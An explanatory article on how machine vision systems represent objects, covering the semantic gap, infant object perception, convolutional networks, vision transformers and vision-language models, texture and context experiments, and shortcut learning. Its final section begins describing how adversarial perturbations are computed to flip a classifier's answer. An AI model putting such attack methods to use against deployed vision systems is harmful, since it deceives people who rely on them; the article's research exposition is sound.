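# What machine vision systems perceive of objects, and how they fail in use

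## From an array of pixels to the perception of an object

Machine vision is the branch of computer science concerned with extracting useful information from images. Its systems read number plates, mark suspicious areas on X-rays, search security footage for weapons and help to steer robotaxis. General-purpose chatbots now also accept pictures and answer questions about them. Nearly all of these systems use neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable settings called weights. A training program adjusts the weights over many examples until the output is close to the desired one. As of late 2026, the best general models match or beat people on many visual tasks but still fail some that people find easy. It is harder to determine how much these systems perceive of the objects in front of a camera than how often they answer correctly, because they can reach a correct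 answer in several ways.

A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a usual input size for an image classifier, reaches a program only as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which give the strength of red, green and blue at each pixel. Suppose it shows a mug on a cluttered desk. If the camera turns slightly, so that the picture moves a few pixels to the left, each position takes the value of a near neighbour. Because the desk is cluttered, most of the numbers change, even though the mug is the same. Walking round the desk changes the picture far more, since a new viewpoint brings new shadows, shading and highlights, as *Image Search Engines*, an overview of picture search, points out. Conversely, a few dozen altered pixels can be the difference between a closed door and one that is ajar. The distance between two arrays of numbers is therefore a poor guide to whether they show the same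 thing.

### The semantic gap

The builders of picture search engines met this problem in the 1990s, when the web made huge numbers of images available. Their programs compared images by colour, texture and outline, while their users wanted a picture of a certain thing, or one that conveyed a certain message. In *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, Smeulders, Worring and colleagues (2000) attributed most of the disappointment with early systems to a failure to recognise the "semantic gap", the mismatch between what a program can extract from an image and what the image means to a particular user in a particular situation. In one of their examples, a rule that groups images by shades of blue in the upper part is quite useful for separating outdoor scenes from the rest, but makes no reference to sky. Keywords were an alternative, but labelling thousands of images was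 expensive and the labels were seldom complete. For example, a photograph of a painting filed only under its title and painter will not turn up for someone searching for a woman at a window.

The term has since spread to machine vision in general, where it means the difference between the information computed from pixels and the meaning a person finds in the same image. Smeulders and colleagues distinguished it from a "sensory gap" between an object in the world and the information that can be derived from a recording of it. Two different solid objects can produce identical flat images, and the part that distinguishes them may be out of sight. Better processing cannot recover what the camera never recorded, so a machine that misses a pedestrian in thick fog may have failed because the image contained no information about the pedestrian.

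The semantic gap is also wider for some images than for others. Frontal portraits against a plain background vary in only a few ways, so a programmer can specify much about them in advance, while pictures on the internet vary without limit. Smeulders and colleagues thought that closing the gap for all pictures would require at least solving general object recognition from a single image, which nobody had done by 2000. Today's networks usually name the main thing in an ordinary photograph correctly, and the gap has narrowed to that extent, but a person gets more than a name from looking at a picture.

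### What perceiving an object involves

A person who perceives the mug separates it from the desk, sees its body and handle as one object, recognizes its three-dimensional shape, keeps track of it when somebody carries it behind a laptop, knows that it is a mug, and can tell that it is full. Adults combine these abilities so smoothly that evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of all.

Separating an object from its background defeated the programmers of the 1970s, although it looks like the simplest of these tasks. David Marr described their difficulties in *The Immediate Representation of Visible Surfaces*, a chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*. They wanted to divide an image into regions that correspond to objects, but they could not say what should count as an object. "Is a nose an object? Is a head one?" Marr asked, and he raised the same question about a man on horseback. He answered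 that any of these can be an object or a part of a larger one, depending on how one wants to think of it. The pixels gave little help either. Marr printed a photograph of two overlapping leaves together with its brightness values. People easily see two leaves, but along one stretch of the edge between them the values change too little for a program to recover the edge from them alone. Elsewhere, the strongest changes in brightness often come from the lighting and do not mark an object.

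Psychologists have studied how people see separate parts as one object by testing babies, who do not yet know many kinds of object. *Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990) reviews a series of these experiments. In one, four-month-olds watched a rod with its middle hidden behind a block until their looking time had fallen by half. They then saw, in turn, a complete rod and a broken rod, made of two short pieces with a gap between them. Babies look longer at what seems new to them. If the two visible ends had moved together, the babies then looked longer at the broken rod, which suggests that they had seen the original as one connected object. They did so whether or not the ends matched in colour, texture and shape. If the rod had stood still, they looked equally at both displays, however well the ends matched. Adults use colour and aligned edges as well as motion.

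A further experiment put the babies in a chair that swung to and fro. The swinging made the image of a stationary rod slide across their field of view, but they still treated it like any other stationary rod. When the rod moved with the chair, so that its image hardly shifted, they saw it as one object. The rod's motion in the world seems to have mattered, rather than its motion in the image, which would mean that babies work out surfaces and distances before objects.

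Spelke accounted for these results with four principles. Two points lie on one object only if an unbroken path of surface connects them (cohesion), and on different objects only if no such path does (boundedness). A viewer interprets motion as rigid where possible (rigidity), and interprets separated things as moving independently of each other (no action at a distance). Spelke (1994) later arranged the set as cohesion, continuity and contact. The principles require no knowledge of kinds of thing, but they do not find every boundary. A horse and its rider move together, so the viewer has to recognise horses and riders to find where the horse ends. The principles do rule out many groupings, such as an object made up of the horse's leg and the ground beneath it. Smeulders and colleagues made a similar point about machines, that objects are easier to find in video than in a still picture because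 the points of an object move together. Most image classifiers have learned from still photographs, which lack the motion cue that four-month-olds rely on.

Motion also affects whether viewers treat a thing as persisting when it passes out of sight. Spelke and colleagues showed babies an object that disappeared behind one screen and, after a pause, came out from behind a second, with nothing visible in the space between. These babies afterwards looked longer at a display of one object than at a display of two, as if they had expected two. When the object did cross the space between the screens, a first experiment suggested that babies counted one object, but a repetition with a control group found no clear preference. Adults keep track of things far more flexibly, which seems to require a record that psychologists call an "object file", an idea Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs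 set out in a 1992 paper. *Probing the language of perception* (Caulfield, Halberda and Green, 2026) defines an object file as a perceptual representation that continues to refer to an object over time and retains the features the viewer perceives now or perceived recently. For example, a viewer who sees a speck in the sky turn out to be a bird has followed one thing throughout, although its perceived size, shape and even category have changed.

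The classic proposal for three-dimensional shape is also Marr's. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of the same book, starts with an array I(x, y), the brightness at each point of the image, and derives shape from it in three stages. The "primal sketch" describes the changes in brightness and their layout in terms of edges, blobs and ends of lines. The "2½-D sketch" gives the slant and rough distance of every visible bit of surface relative to the viewer. The "3-D model" describes the shape in coordinates fixed to the object, so the description stays the same when the viewer moves. For the mug, the stages would produce outlines and blotches, then a surface that curves away on both sides, then an upright cylinder with a loop attached.

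Marr left names and uses out of all three stages, partly because of clinical evidence. In 1973 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington gave a lecture at MIT about patients with damage to one side of the brain. Those with damage to the right parietal lobe could name a pail seen from the side and knew what it was for, but when they saw it from above they vehemently denied that it could be a pail. Those with damage on the left often had no language and could not show what an object was for, but they could convey that they understood its shape, even from an odd angle. Marr concluded that the brain stores shape separately from use and purpose. For judging machines, the more useful lesson may be that correctly naming an object from a familiar view is weak evidence of understanding its shape. It is even weaker evidence of understanding the object's state, since "mug" is correct whether the mug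 is full or empty.

### How the models work and what they learn to predict

A convolutional network describes an image by applying small filters across it. A filter in the lowest layer might cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours and so have 27 weights. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, and usually sets negative sums to zero. The results form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to a stack of such maps. At intervals the network reduces the number of positions in the grid, so that later numbers depend on larger areas of the picture. In ResNet-50, a common design, the photograph of the mug ends up as a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. The network averages each of these numbers over the 49 positions, and a last layer turns the averages into one score for every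 category.

The usual training target is a single label per photograph. ImageNet, the standard collection, has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The training program converts the scores into probabilities and adjusts the weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The label "mug" applies to the whole picture, and nothing in the calculation indicates which part of it is the mug, so the desk, the spoon and the light from the window may all have raised the score.

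Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, dropped the filters and treated a picture much like a sentence. Their vision transformer cuts an image of height H and width W into square patches of side P, which makes N = HW/P² patches. For the mug and patches of 16 by 16 pixels, N = 50,176/256 = 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and one learned multiplication turns these into a vector, a list of fixed length. The network adds a learned vector for the patch's position and puts one extra vector, the classification token, at the front. The smallest version has 12 layers. In each layer, every one of the 197 vectors takes in a weighted mixture of the others, with weights that depend on what the vectors contain, and a small network then processes each vector separately. A classifier predicts the label from the final state of the classification token.

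In a convolutional network, every layer works on neighbouring positions, and a shift in the picture produces a similar shift in the feature maps. A vision transformer starts with almost none of this structure and has to learn even which patches lie next to each other from data. Trained only on ImageNet, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After training on 303 million images, it reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same collection. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that large-scale training outweighs built-in assumptions about images.

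Their training target was still one label per image, and patches, like filters, are not objects. The grid is laid out without regard to what the image shows, so one patch may hold half the handle and a piece of desk, while the whole mug spreads over dozens of patches. Even so, a network may learn which patches belong together. Researchers look for this with probes, which are simple classifiers that they train on a network's internal numbers.

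A detector, by contrast, is designed to output objects. It usually starts with a convolutional network or a transformer and keeps the grid of features instead of averaging it. At each position, or for each of a fixed number of slots, it computes a score for every category and four numbers that define a rectangle. A last step discards low scores and, in many designs, rectangles that nearly coincide. For the training data, people have drawn a box round every object on a list of categories, and the training program penalises wrong labels, misplaced boxes and boxes where the annotators drew none. An "object" here is a row in a table with a rectangle, a category and a score. The annotators' list determines what can count as one. If nobody has ever boxed a mattress, training teaches the detector to treat a mattress on the motorway as background. Newer detectors that accept any phrase as a category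 loosen this restriction. A standard detector also processes each video frame separately, so a separate tracking program has to link the boxes from one frame to the next and keep a record of a cyclist who is hidden behind a van.

Segmentation models replace the rectangle with an outline. In semantic segmentation, the training target is a category for every pixel (50,176 of them in the mug photograph), so two overlapping mugs merge into a single area of "mug". In instance segmentation, the target is a separate mask, or set of pixels, for each object. Meta's Segment Anything model of 2023 needs no categories. A user clicks on a point and the model returns a mask. Since a user who clicks on the handle may want either the handle or the whole mug, the model can return three candidate masks for the user to choose from. Offering candidates is a sensible way to deal with Marr's question about the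 nose, but it doesn't answer it. A mask ordinarily covers only the visible pixels, so the output omits the part of the mug behind the laptop.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) examines the common design, in which a small translating network connects a vision encoder to a language model already trained on text. The encoder, usually a vision transformer trained to match photographs with captions, produces a vector for each patch of the image. The translating network converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the user's question as one sequence and predicts the answer piece by piece. When developers train the combined model, they usually count only errors in the text, where the model must predict the next word of a caption or an answer. Some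 recent models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, have no encoder and feed the patches to the language model almost raw.

In such a model, an object appears as a word, or as coordinates written as text if the training examples contained them. The network need not represent the mug in any one compact place. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) used causal tracing, which alters internal numbers and measures the effect on the answer. They found that the image vectors with a large effect often lay outside the region the question was about.

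### What a failure may mean

Suppose someone edits a photograph of an ostrich to give it three legs, and a vision-language model answers "two" when asked how many legs the ostrich has. The network may not have extracted the information about the third leg from the pixels, or it may have extracted the information but not used it to answer. Or training may never have required the model to count, since "two" is correct for nearly every ostrich in the training data. This last explanation concerns training, while the first two concern the finished network, so it can be true together with either of them.

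In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) found a clear case of a model failing to extract information from an image. They trained small vision-language models without an encoder and measured the error L in predicting the same text with the real image, with its patches shuffled, and with a uniform grey image. L(grey) − L(shuffled) measures what the model gains from the patches regardless of their order, and L(shuffled) − L(real) measures what it gains from their arrangement, which includes any reading of words and figures. On images of documents, a model with 323 million parameters gained 0.06 nats (a unit of information) from the arrangement, while the same model with a pretrained encoder gained 0.70. When the answer contained digits that had to come from the document, the model with the encoder got 62% of them right with the grey image and 90% with the real one. Without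 the encoder, the real image added only 2 to 3 percentage points.

Larger versions of the encoder-free model, up to about a billion parameters, gained no more from the arrangement of documents than smaller ones. Yet Gemma 4 12B and other public models without an encoder gained 0.53 to 0.76 nats, close to the models that have one, so the deficit seems to come from an early phase of training rather than from the design. During that phase the error on documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats, but replacing the real image with a grey one never raised it by more than 0.11. The model was mostly learning language, though the falling error alone would have suggested progress in vision.

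The ostrich is a real test case, and here information about the true count does seem to reach the language model. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three models on 197 pairs of pictures, one normal and one edited so that the correct count changed. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered 138 of the normal pictures correctly but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it repeated its old answer after the edit. Zhou and colleagues then trained probes on each layer of the language model. When the model gave the usual number for an edited picture, a reliable probe favoured the true number at some middle layer in 49.8% of cases. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 62.5%. Later layers moved back towards the usual number.

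A probe can only show that information is available, so Zhou and colleagues also intervened. They took the internal state that the edited picture produced at a given layer and put it into the run with the normal picture. At early and middle layers this had little effect on the answer, but from about three-quarters of the way through the network it modestly shifted the balance towards the true number. This is good evidence of "extracted but not used" for about half of the failures in the smallest model, the only one in which they intervened. It doesn't settle whether the other failures are of the same kind.

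Other results support this, some more strongly than others. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) took 83 cases in which one model's answer hardly responded to a change in the picture. In all six models tested, a probe on the vision encoder could tell the changed pictures from the originals with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.79, far above the rate at which the answers changed. This is limited evidence, because a trace of the change in the encoder may not be enough to answer the question. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that language models make too little use of the visual information they contain on all four tasks it covers, which include finding corresponding parts in two pictures and recognising an art style. The babies in Spelke's experiments likewise could detect aligned edges but did not use them to decide what belonged together.

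The claim that detail was "never required" needs evidence about the data. Zhou and colleagues blurred the images of twelve standard tests in seven steps, until no outline was distinguishable. On RePOPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, about half the answers stayed the same at every step, and more than 90% of these were correct. Some of them may have been justified, since a blurred picture still contains colours and rough layout. But a test that marks such answers correct does not require the detail it is meant to test, and training data can have the same weakness. A model can then use a shortcut instead of that detail. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, such as the blue at the top of an outdoor photograph or the usual number of legs.

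If the data are at fault, different data should help, and they did in the ostrich case. Further training on edited pictures raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the cases studied from 11.6% to 65.2%. The model may have learned to count once it had to, or it may have learned another shortcut, that the answer for pictures of this kind is an unusual number. Only a test on quite different edited pictures could show which explanation is right.

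The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If a network never extracts the information, it needs a better encoder, longer training or a sharper image. If it extracts the information but ignores it, the later layers need to be changed so that they use it. If the training never required the information, more of the same data may change very little. Much of the dispute over whether these systems lack understanding, or only data and scale, depends on which explanation is most common. A wrong answer alone seldom shows which one applies. An investigator also needs access to the network's internal numbers and its training data, and outsiders have neither for most of the largest commercial models.

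## Experiments that change an object's texture, pose or surroundings

Researchers can test how a cue affects a vision model's answers without access to the network's internal numbers. They change one cue in a picture, such as the object's surface, its orientation or the scene around it, while keeping the object recognisable to a person. Then they check whether the model's answer changes with the cue. If a classifier answers "mug" when the mug stands on a desk and "bowl" when the same mug stands on a tablecloth, the tablecloth has affected the answer. Accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot reveal this, because those photographs mostly show objects with their usual surfaces in their usual places. The classic experiments date from 2018 and 2019 and mostly concern convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so their figures are out of date, but researchers still use the design.

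### Texture against shape

The best-known test picture is a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made it for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another but keeps the first image's outlines. ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71% for the ordinary photograph of the cat. It gave "Indian elephant" 64% for the repainted version, and nearly all of the rest went to a lemur and a black swan.

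They produced 1,280 such conflict images from 16 everyday categories, using only source pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not favour shape or texture. If S is the number of answers that match the category of the shape, and T the number that match the category of the texture, then

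shape bias = S / (S + T).

The calculation excludes answers that match neither category. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

To test whether the networks' design was responsible for their reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues restyled all of ImageNet to look like randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The same architecture could evidently learn to rely on shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet photographs had done little to produce this.

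A network needs little information about an object's overall shape to do well on ImageNet. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, which score each small patch of a picture separately for every category and then average the scores. The average ignores where the patches lie relative to each other, so a picture of five loose wheels could score higher for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct category was still among the five highest-scoring categories for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures, against about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Because each patch has its own score, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches contributed most to a classification. The strongest evidence for the tench, a large freshwater fish, was often a patch of fingers against a greenish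 background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

BagNets show that small patches are enough to classify most of ImageNet, but ordinary networks might still use more than small patches. The evidence on whether they do was already mixed in 2019. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures into texture, the accuracy of VGG-16, an older network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. Deeper, more accurate networks combined more information from distant parts of the picture.

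### Unusual places and unusual poses

The standard example of misleading surroundings comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. The service tagged cows on an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For the third photograph, also by the sea, the closest tag was "mammal".

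Beery and colleagues used pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, which photograph passing animals automatically from a fixed position. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the cameras. It misclassified 19% of the pictures that the same cameras took on other days, and 41% of the pictures from nine cameras not used in training, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The scenery therefore caused many of the errors, but with most of it gone, the error rate at new places was still more than twice as high as at the familiar ones. A new camera also brings different lighting, distances and angles, and some of the cameras used infrared while others used a white flash. The experiment measures the effect of all these changes together, so it does not show how much of the loss is due to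 the background alone.

Pasting an object into a scene better isolates the effect of the surroundings. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and moved it around in a photograph of a living room. A leading detector of the time missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one. The detector also sometimes missed a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, or labelled a chair a couch. Across 29 images, the pasted object altered the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions, by a fairly lenient standard of matching. That fell to 4.5% when Rosenfeld and colleagues excluded every position where the pasted object overlapped another. Most of the changes therefore came from the pasted object covering others, but some affected objects that were still in full view.

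One reason may be that a detector describes an object using features from both the rectangle around it and a wide area beyond. In one picture tested by Rosenfeld and colleagues, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's rectangle did not correct the label. Also blanking the pixels inside the rectangle that were not part of the cat produced "cat", and then adding random noise outside the rectangle produced "dog". They also raised a problem with their method, since a cut-out object has abrupt edges unlike those in natural photographs. People ignore such edges, but a network trained only on real photographs has had no examples to learn this from.

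In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) changed the position and orientation of objects but kept their texture. They rendered 30 detailed computer models of vehicles and street objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, correctly identified the object in 83% of ordinary views. For random poses, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

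That figure reflects distance as well as rotation, because the random poses also placed some objects far from the camera, where they were very small, and the correct answers were concentrated among the near ones. A fairer way to measure the effect of rotation is to start from a pose that the network gets right and turn the object about one axis. A turn of eight to ten degrees could be enough to produce an error. Such a turn would not change Marr's 3-D model, which describes an object in coordinates fixed to the object itself. Adding failed poses to the training data did not help much, since the retrained network did no better on other objects of the same categories.

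ObjectNet, a test set by Barbu and colleagues, applied the same idea to real photographs. Its makers commissioned new pictures instead of collecting them from the internet, and controlled the camera's viewpoint, according to *Spoken ObjectNet* (2021). The licence forbids training on the set. ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports a drop in accuracy of about 40 to 45% from ImageNet to ObjectNet.

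*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argue that Barbu and colleagues confused recognising an object with finding it. An ImageNet picture often contains a single object, while ObjectNet's rooms contain several, so a model may be marked wrong for naming the chair when the label is "teapot". This is a good objection, and cropping the pictures would address it. The camera-trap results give some idea of how much cropping might help. Cropping those pictures removed about half of the errors at new places, but models still made more errors there than at old places.

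### Shortcuts, and why training error misses them

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many of these failures come from shortcuts. Standard tests do not expose these shortcuts because the test pictures are usually a random sample from the same collection as the training pictures, so the same coincidences appear in both. Animals take shortcuts too, and the paper describes rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a maze until the experimenters found that they were smelling the paint. Similarly, one network learned to recognise the hospital's marker on an X-ray instead of pneumonia.

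An invented data set shows why the training error doesn't reveal that a program relies on an object's surroundings. Suppose a program must tell mugs from bowls, and in the training pictures every mug stands on a desk and every bowl on a cloth. The variable h records whether the object has a handle, and b records whether it stands on a desk or a cloth. The surface fills more of the picture, so suppose b is twice as strong a signal as h.

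| Picture | Handle, h | Surface, b | Correct answer, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on a desk (training) | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Bowl on a cloth (training) | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Mug on a cloth (new) | +1 | −2 | +1 |

The program computes z = u·h + v·b, with adjustable weights u and v, and answers "mug" if z is positive. With the usual way of turning z into a probability, the error −log p on every training picture is log(1 + e^−(u + 2v)), which depends only on u + 2v. The weights u = 10, v = 0 use only the handle, while u = 0, v = 5 use only the surface, and both have the same error on the training pictures and on any further pictures of the same kind. The training data therefore provide no basis for choosing between the two rules. For the mug on a cloth, however, z = u − 2v, so the handle rule gives +10 and answers "mug", while the surface rule gives −10 and does not.

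The training procedure determines the weights instead. If both weights start at zero, and each step changes them in the direction that reduces the error fastest, every step changes v twice as much as u, because the surface cue is twice as strong. So v is always 2u. The mug on a cloth then gets z = u − 4u = −3u, and the program answers "bowl". Training on a million more mugs on desks would not change this answer, but including some mugs on cloths would, because the surface rule would then make mistakes during training.

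Real networks have far more weights, but Geirhos and colleagues produced the same effect in a small one by training it on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to tell the shapes apart by their positions, and when the positions changed it did no better than guessing. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, since it applies the same filters everywhere. The shortcuts a network can take therefore depend on its design as well as its data. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that larger datasets alone would remove shortcuts.

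### Newer models on the same manipulations

Shape bias has risen since 2018, at least in large models. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) described a vision transformer that came closer to people on this measure than any earlier model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original conflict images to a range of vision-language models as a multiple-choice question. The models' shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. CLIP, the encoder in many of these models, scored about 60%. The models tested included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are several generations old by late 2026, so the range is a poor guide to the best current systems.

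Smaller networks trained only on labelled images have changed less. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard vision encoders still mostly follow texture on conflict images, and that adding language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), models that learn to generate images lean more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do, though the result varies a lot between kinds of object. Because of that variation, figures calculated in different ways may not be comparable. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, gives the median of the categories' separate shape biases, which may differ from the shape bias over all images.

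*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, including a stronger one, GPT-5, on objects in unexpected scenes. Li and colleagues asked the models whether a named object was in a picture. GPT-5 made no mistakes on 50 questions where the answer suited the scene. They then asked about different objects in the same pictures, so that the scene suggested the wrong answer. For instance, they asked about a vehicle beside a baseball field, and about a sheep in a rural scene that contained only a cow. GPT-5's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and invented objects, fell from 100 to about 61. Three smaller models' scores fell from between 96 and 98 to about 58. Guessing would give about 50.

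Li and colleagues attribute the drop entirely to the mismatch between object and scene, which seems too strong. They kept the picture the same and changed the object asked about, whereas the elephant experiment kept the object and changed the picture. A vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be harder to see than a bat for reasons unrelated to the mismatch. In their larger test of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6 and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6, but the questions were about objects from the smaller half of those in each picture. Two specialist detectors scored only about 72, which suggests that many of the objects were hard to find. However, small size cannot explain why the models also reported plausible things that were not there, such as a ball on a baseball field.

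### Are conflict images a fair test?

An image that combines one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin, is unlike anything a camera records. A network that follows texture when the two conflict may still be able to use shape. Both objections have now been properly tested, and they considerably change the meaning of the well-known percentages from these experiments.

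Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether the conflict images are recognisable. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. When convolutional networks could choose from all their categories instead of just the 16, they named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The original percentages therefore compare fairly rare successes. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted in 2018 that many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

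Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model recognises shapes or textures. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a model that recognises 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNet models with less and less precision, down to 2 bits each, the networks became less accurate but their shape bias on the conflict images rose, which made them look more human by this measure.

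Their replacement test uses separate pictures for shapes without texture, from categories such as clocks, and textures without shape, from categories such as strawberries. The score is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct category in the model's ranking. By this measure, standard ResNet-50 uses shape and texture about equally, while OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large vision transformers, rely more on shape. On the old conflict images, two of the three OpenCLIP models had shown no clear bias towards either cue. The new test is cleaner, but it measures how well a model recognises each cue alone rather than what the model does when the cues disagree.

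Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised two further objections. In the conflict images the texture covers the background as well as the object, which favours texture in a network that averages over the whole picture. The surface in the invented data set had the same advantage. The icons that people clicked on were also silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. For their own test, Burgert and colleagues took natural photographs and weakened one cue at a time. They cut the pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces, smoothed away fine texture, or removed the colour. Twenty people took part, choosing among written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

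| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The finer shuffle hurt ResNet-50 most, whereas smoothing should have hurt it most if it depended mainly on texture. The network still worked with pieces about 75 pixels wide but failed with pieces of about 37, so it seems to rely on parts of objects, such as a head or a wheel, which Burgert and colleagues call local shape. By their measurements, about half of the texture survived the smoothing, so the 80% probably overstates how well the network does without texture. Relying on texture is also not always a shortcut. They found that networks trained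 on aerial photographs depend on it much more, which is reasonable because a field or a housing estate has no characteristic outline.

The coarser shuffle is a weaker test of overall shape than it seems, since even people kept 97% of their accuracy. A better test needs pictures whose parts don't identify the object without their arrangement. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image model to generate such pictures. For example, the same sixteen square pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it names both pictures correctly, which would happen less than 2% of the time by guessing among the nine categories.

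As expected, BagNets scored only 1% to 6%, and ResNet-50 scored 17%. A vision transformer trained on labels scored 24%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match pictures with text, scored 78%, even though the two had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The best of the 86 models scored almost as high as people. When Doshi and colleagues let patches in the middle layers of DINOv2 exchange information only with their near neighbours, the model's score collapsed, which shows that it had been combining distant parts of the picture.

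This is strong evidence that some networks can use the arrangement of parts, and that others with equal accuracy barely do. It also casts doubt on the 2018 remedy of training on repainted images, which raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Such training does force a network to look beyond the tiny patches used by a BagNet, since a network limited to those patches does badly on repainted images. But the pieces of an anagram are 64 pixels wide, so a network could have learned to use medium-sized parts and still ignore how they fit together.

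### What a changed answer establishes

If only one cue in an image changes and the model's answer changes with it, that cue affected the answer. This test needs only the model's output, so it also works on commercial systems. But it is hard to change one cue without changing others. Style transfer carries over pieces of outline along with the texture, pasting an object into a new scene leaves edges, and a new camera changes the light. The more natural the pictures are, the harder it is to know which of several changes affected the answer.

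A changed answer also doesn't show whether the network failed to extract the shape or extracted it but didn't use it. Gavrikov and colleagues approached this problem without examining the model's internals. They used the same conflict images but reworded the question to ask the model to attend to shape or to texture. Shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the wording, with little effect on accuracy. Information about both cues must have been available for the answers that switched, but the experiment doesn't show whether the network extracted the unused cue for those that stayed the same.

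Finally, experimenters can vary only the cues that someone has thought of. Tests with tench in unusual colours, at unusual angles or in unusual lakes would not have revealed that the network used the anglers' fingers, as long as every picture included an angler. Brendel and Bethge found this because their network was simple enough for them to see which patches of an image it had used.

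## Experiments with perturbations too small for people to notice

An experimenter can have a program search for a cue instead of thinking of one in advance. The program starts with a picture that a network classifies correctly, calculates how the network's output depends on each pixel, and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that changes the output most. The result is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image computed to change a model's answer. People usually see no difference or take the change for faint noise. Researchers have studied these perturbations since 2013 but still disagree about why they work.

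### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. They found one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. The best-known examples come from AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet. After the perturbation, AlexNet classified a series of pictures as an ostrich, all of which it had previously classified correctly. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than two of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can record.

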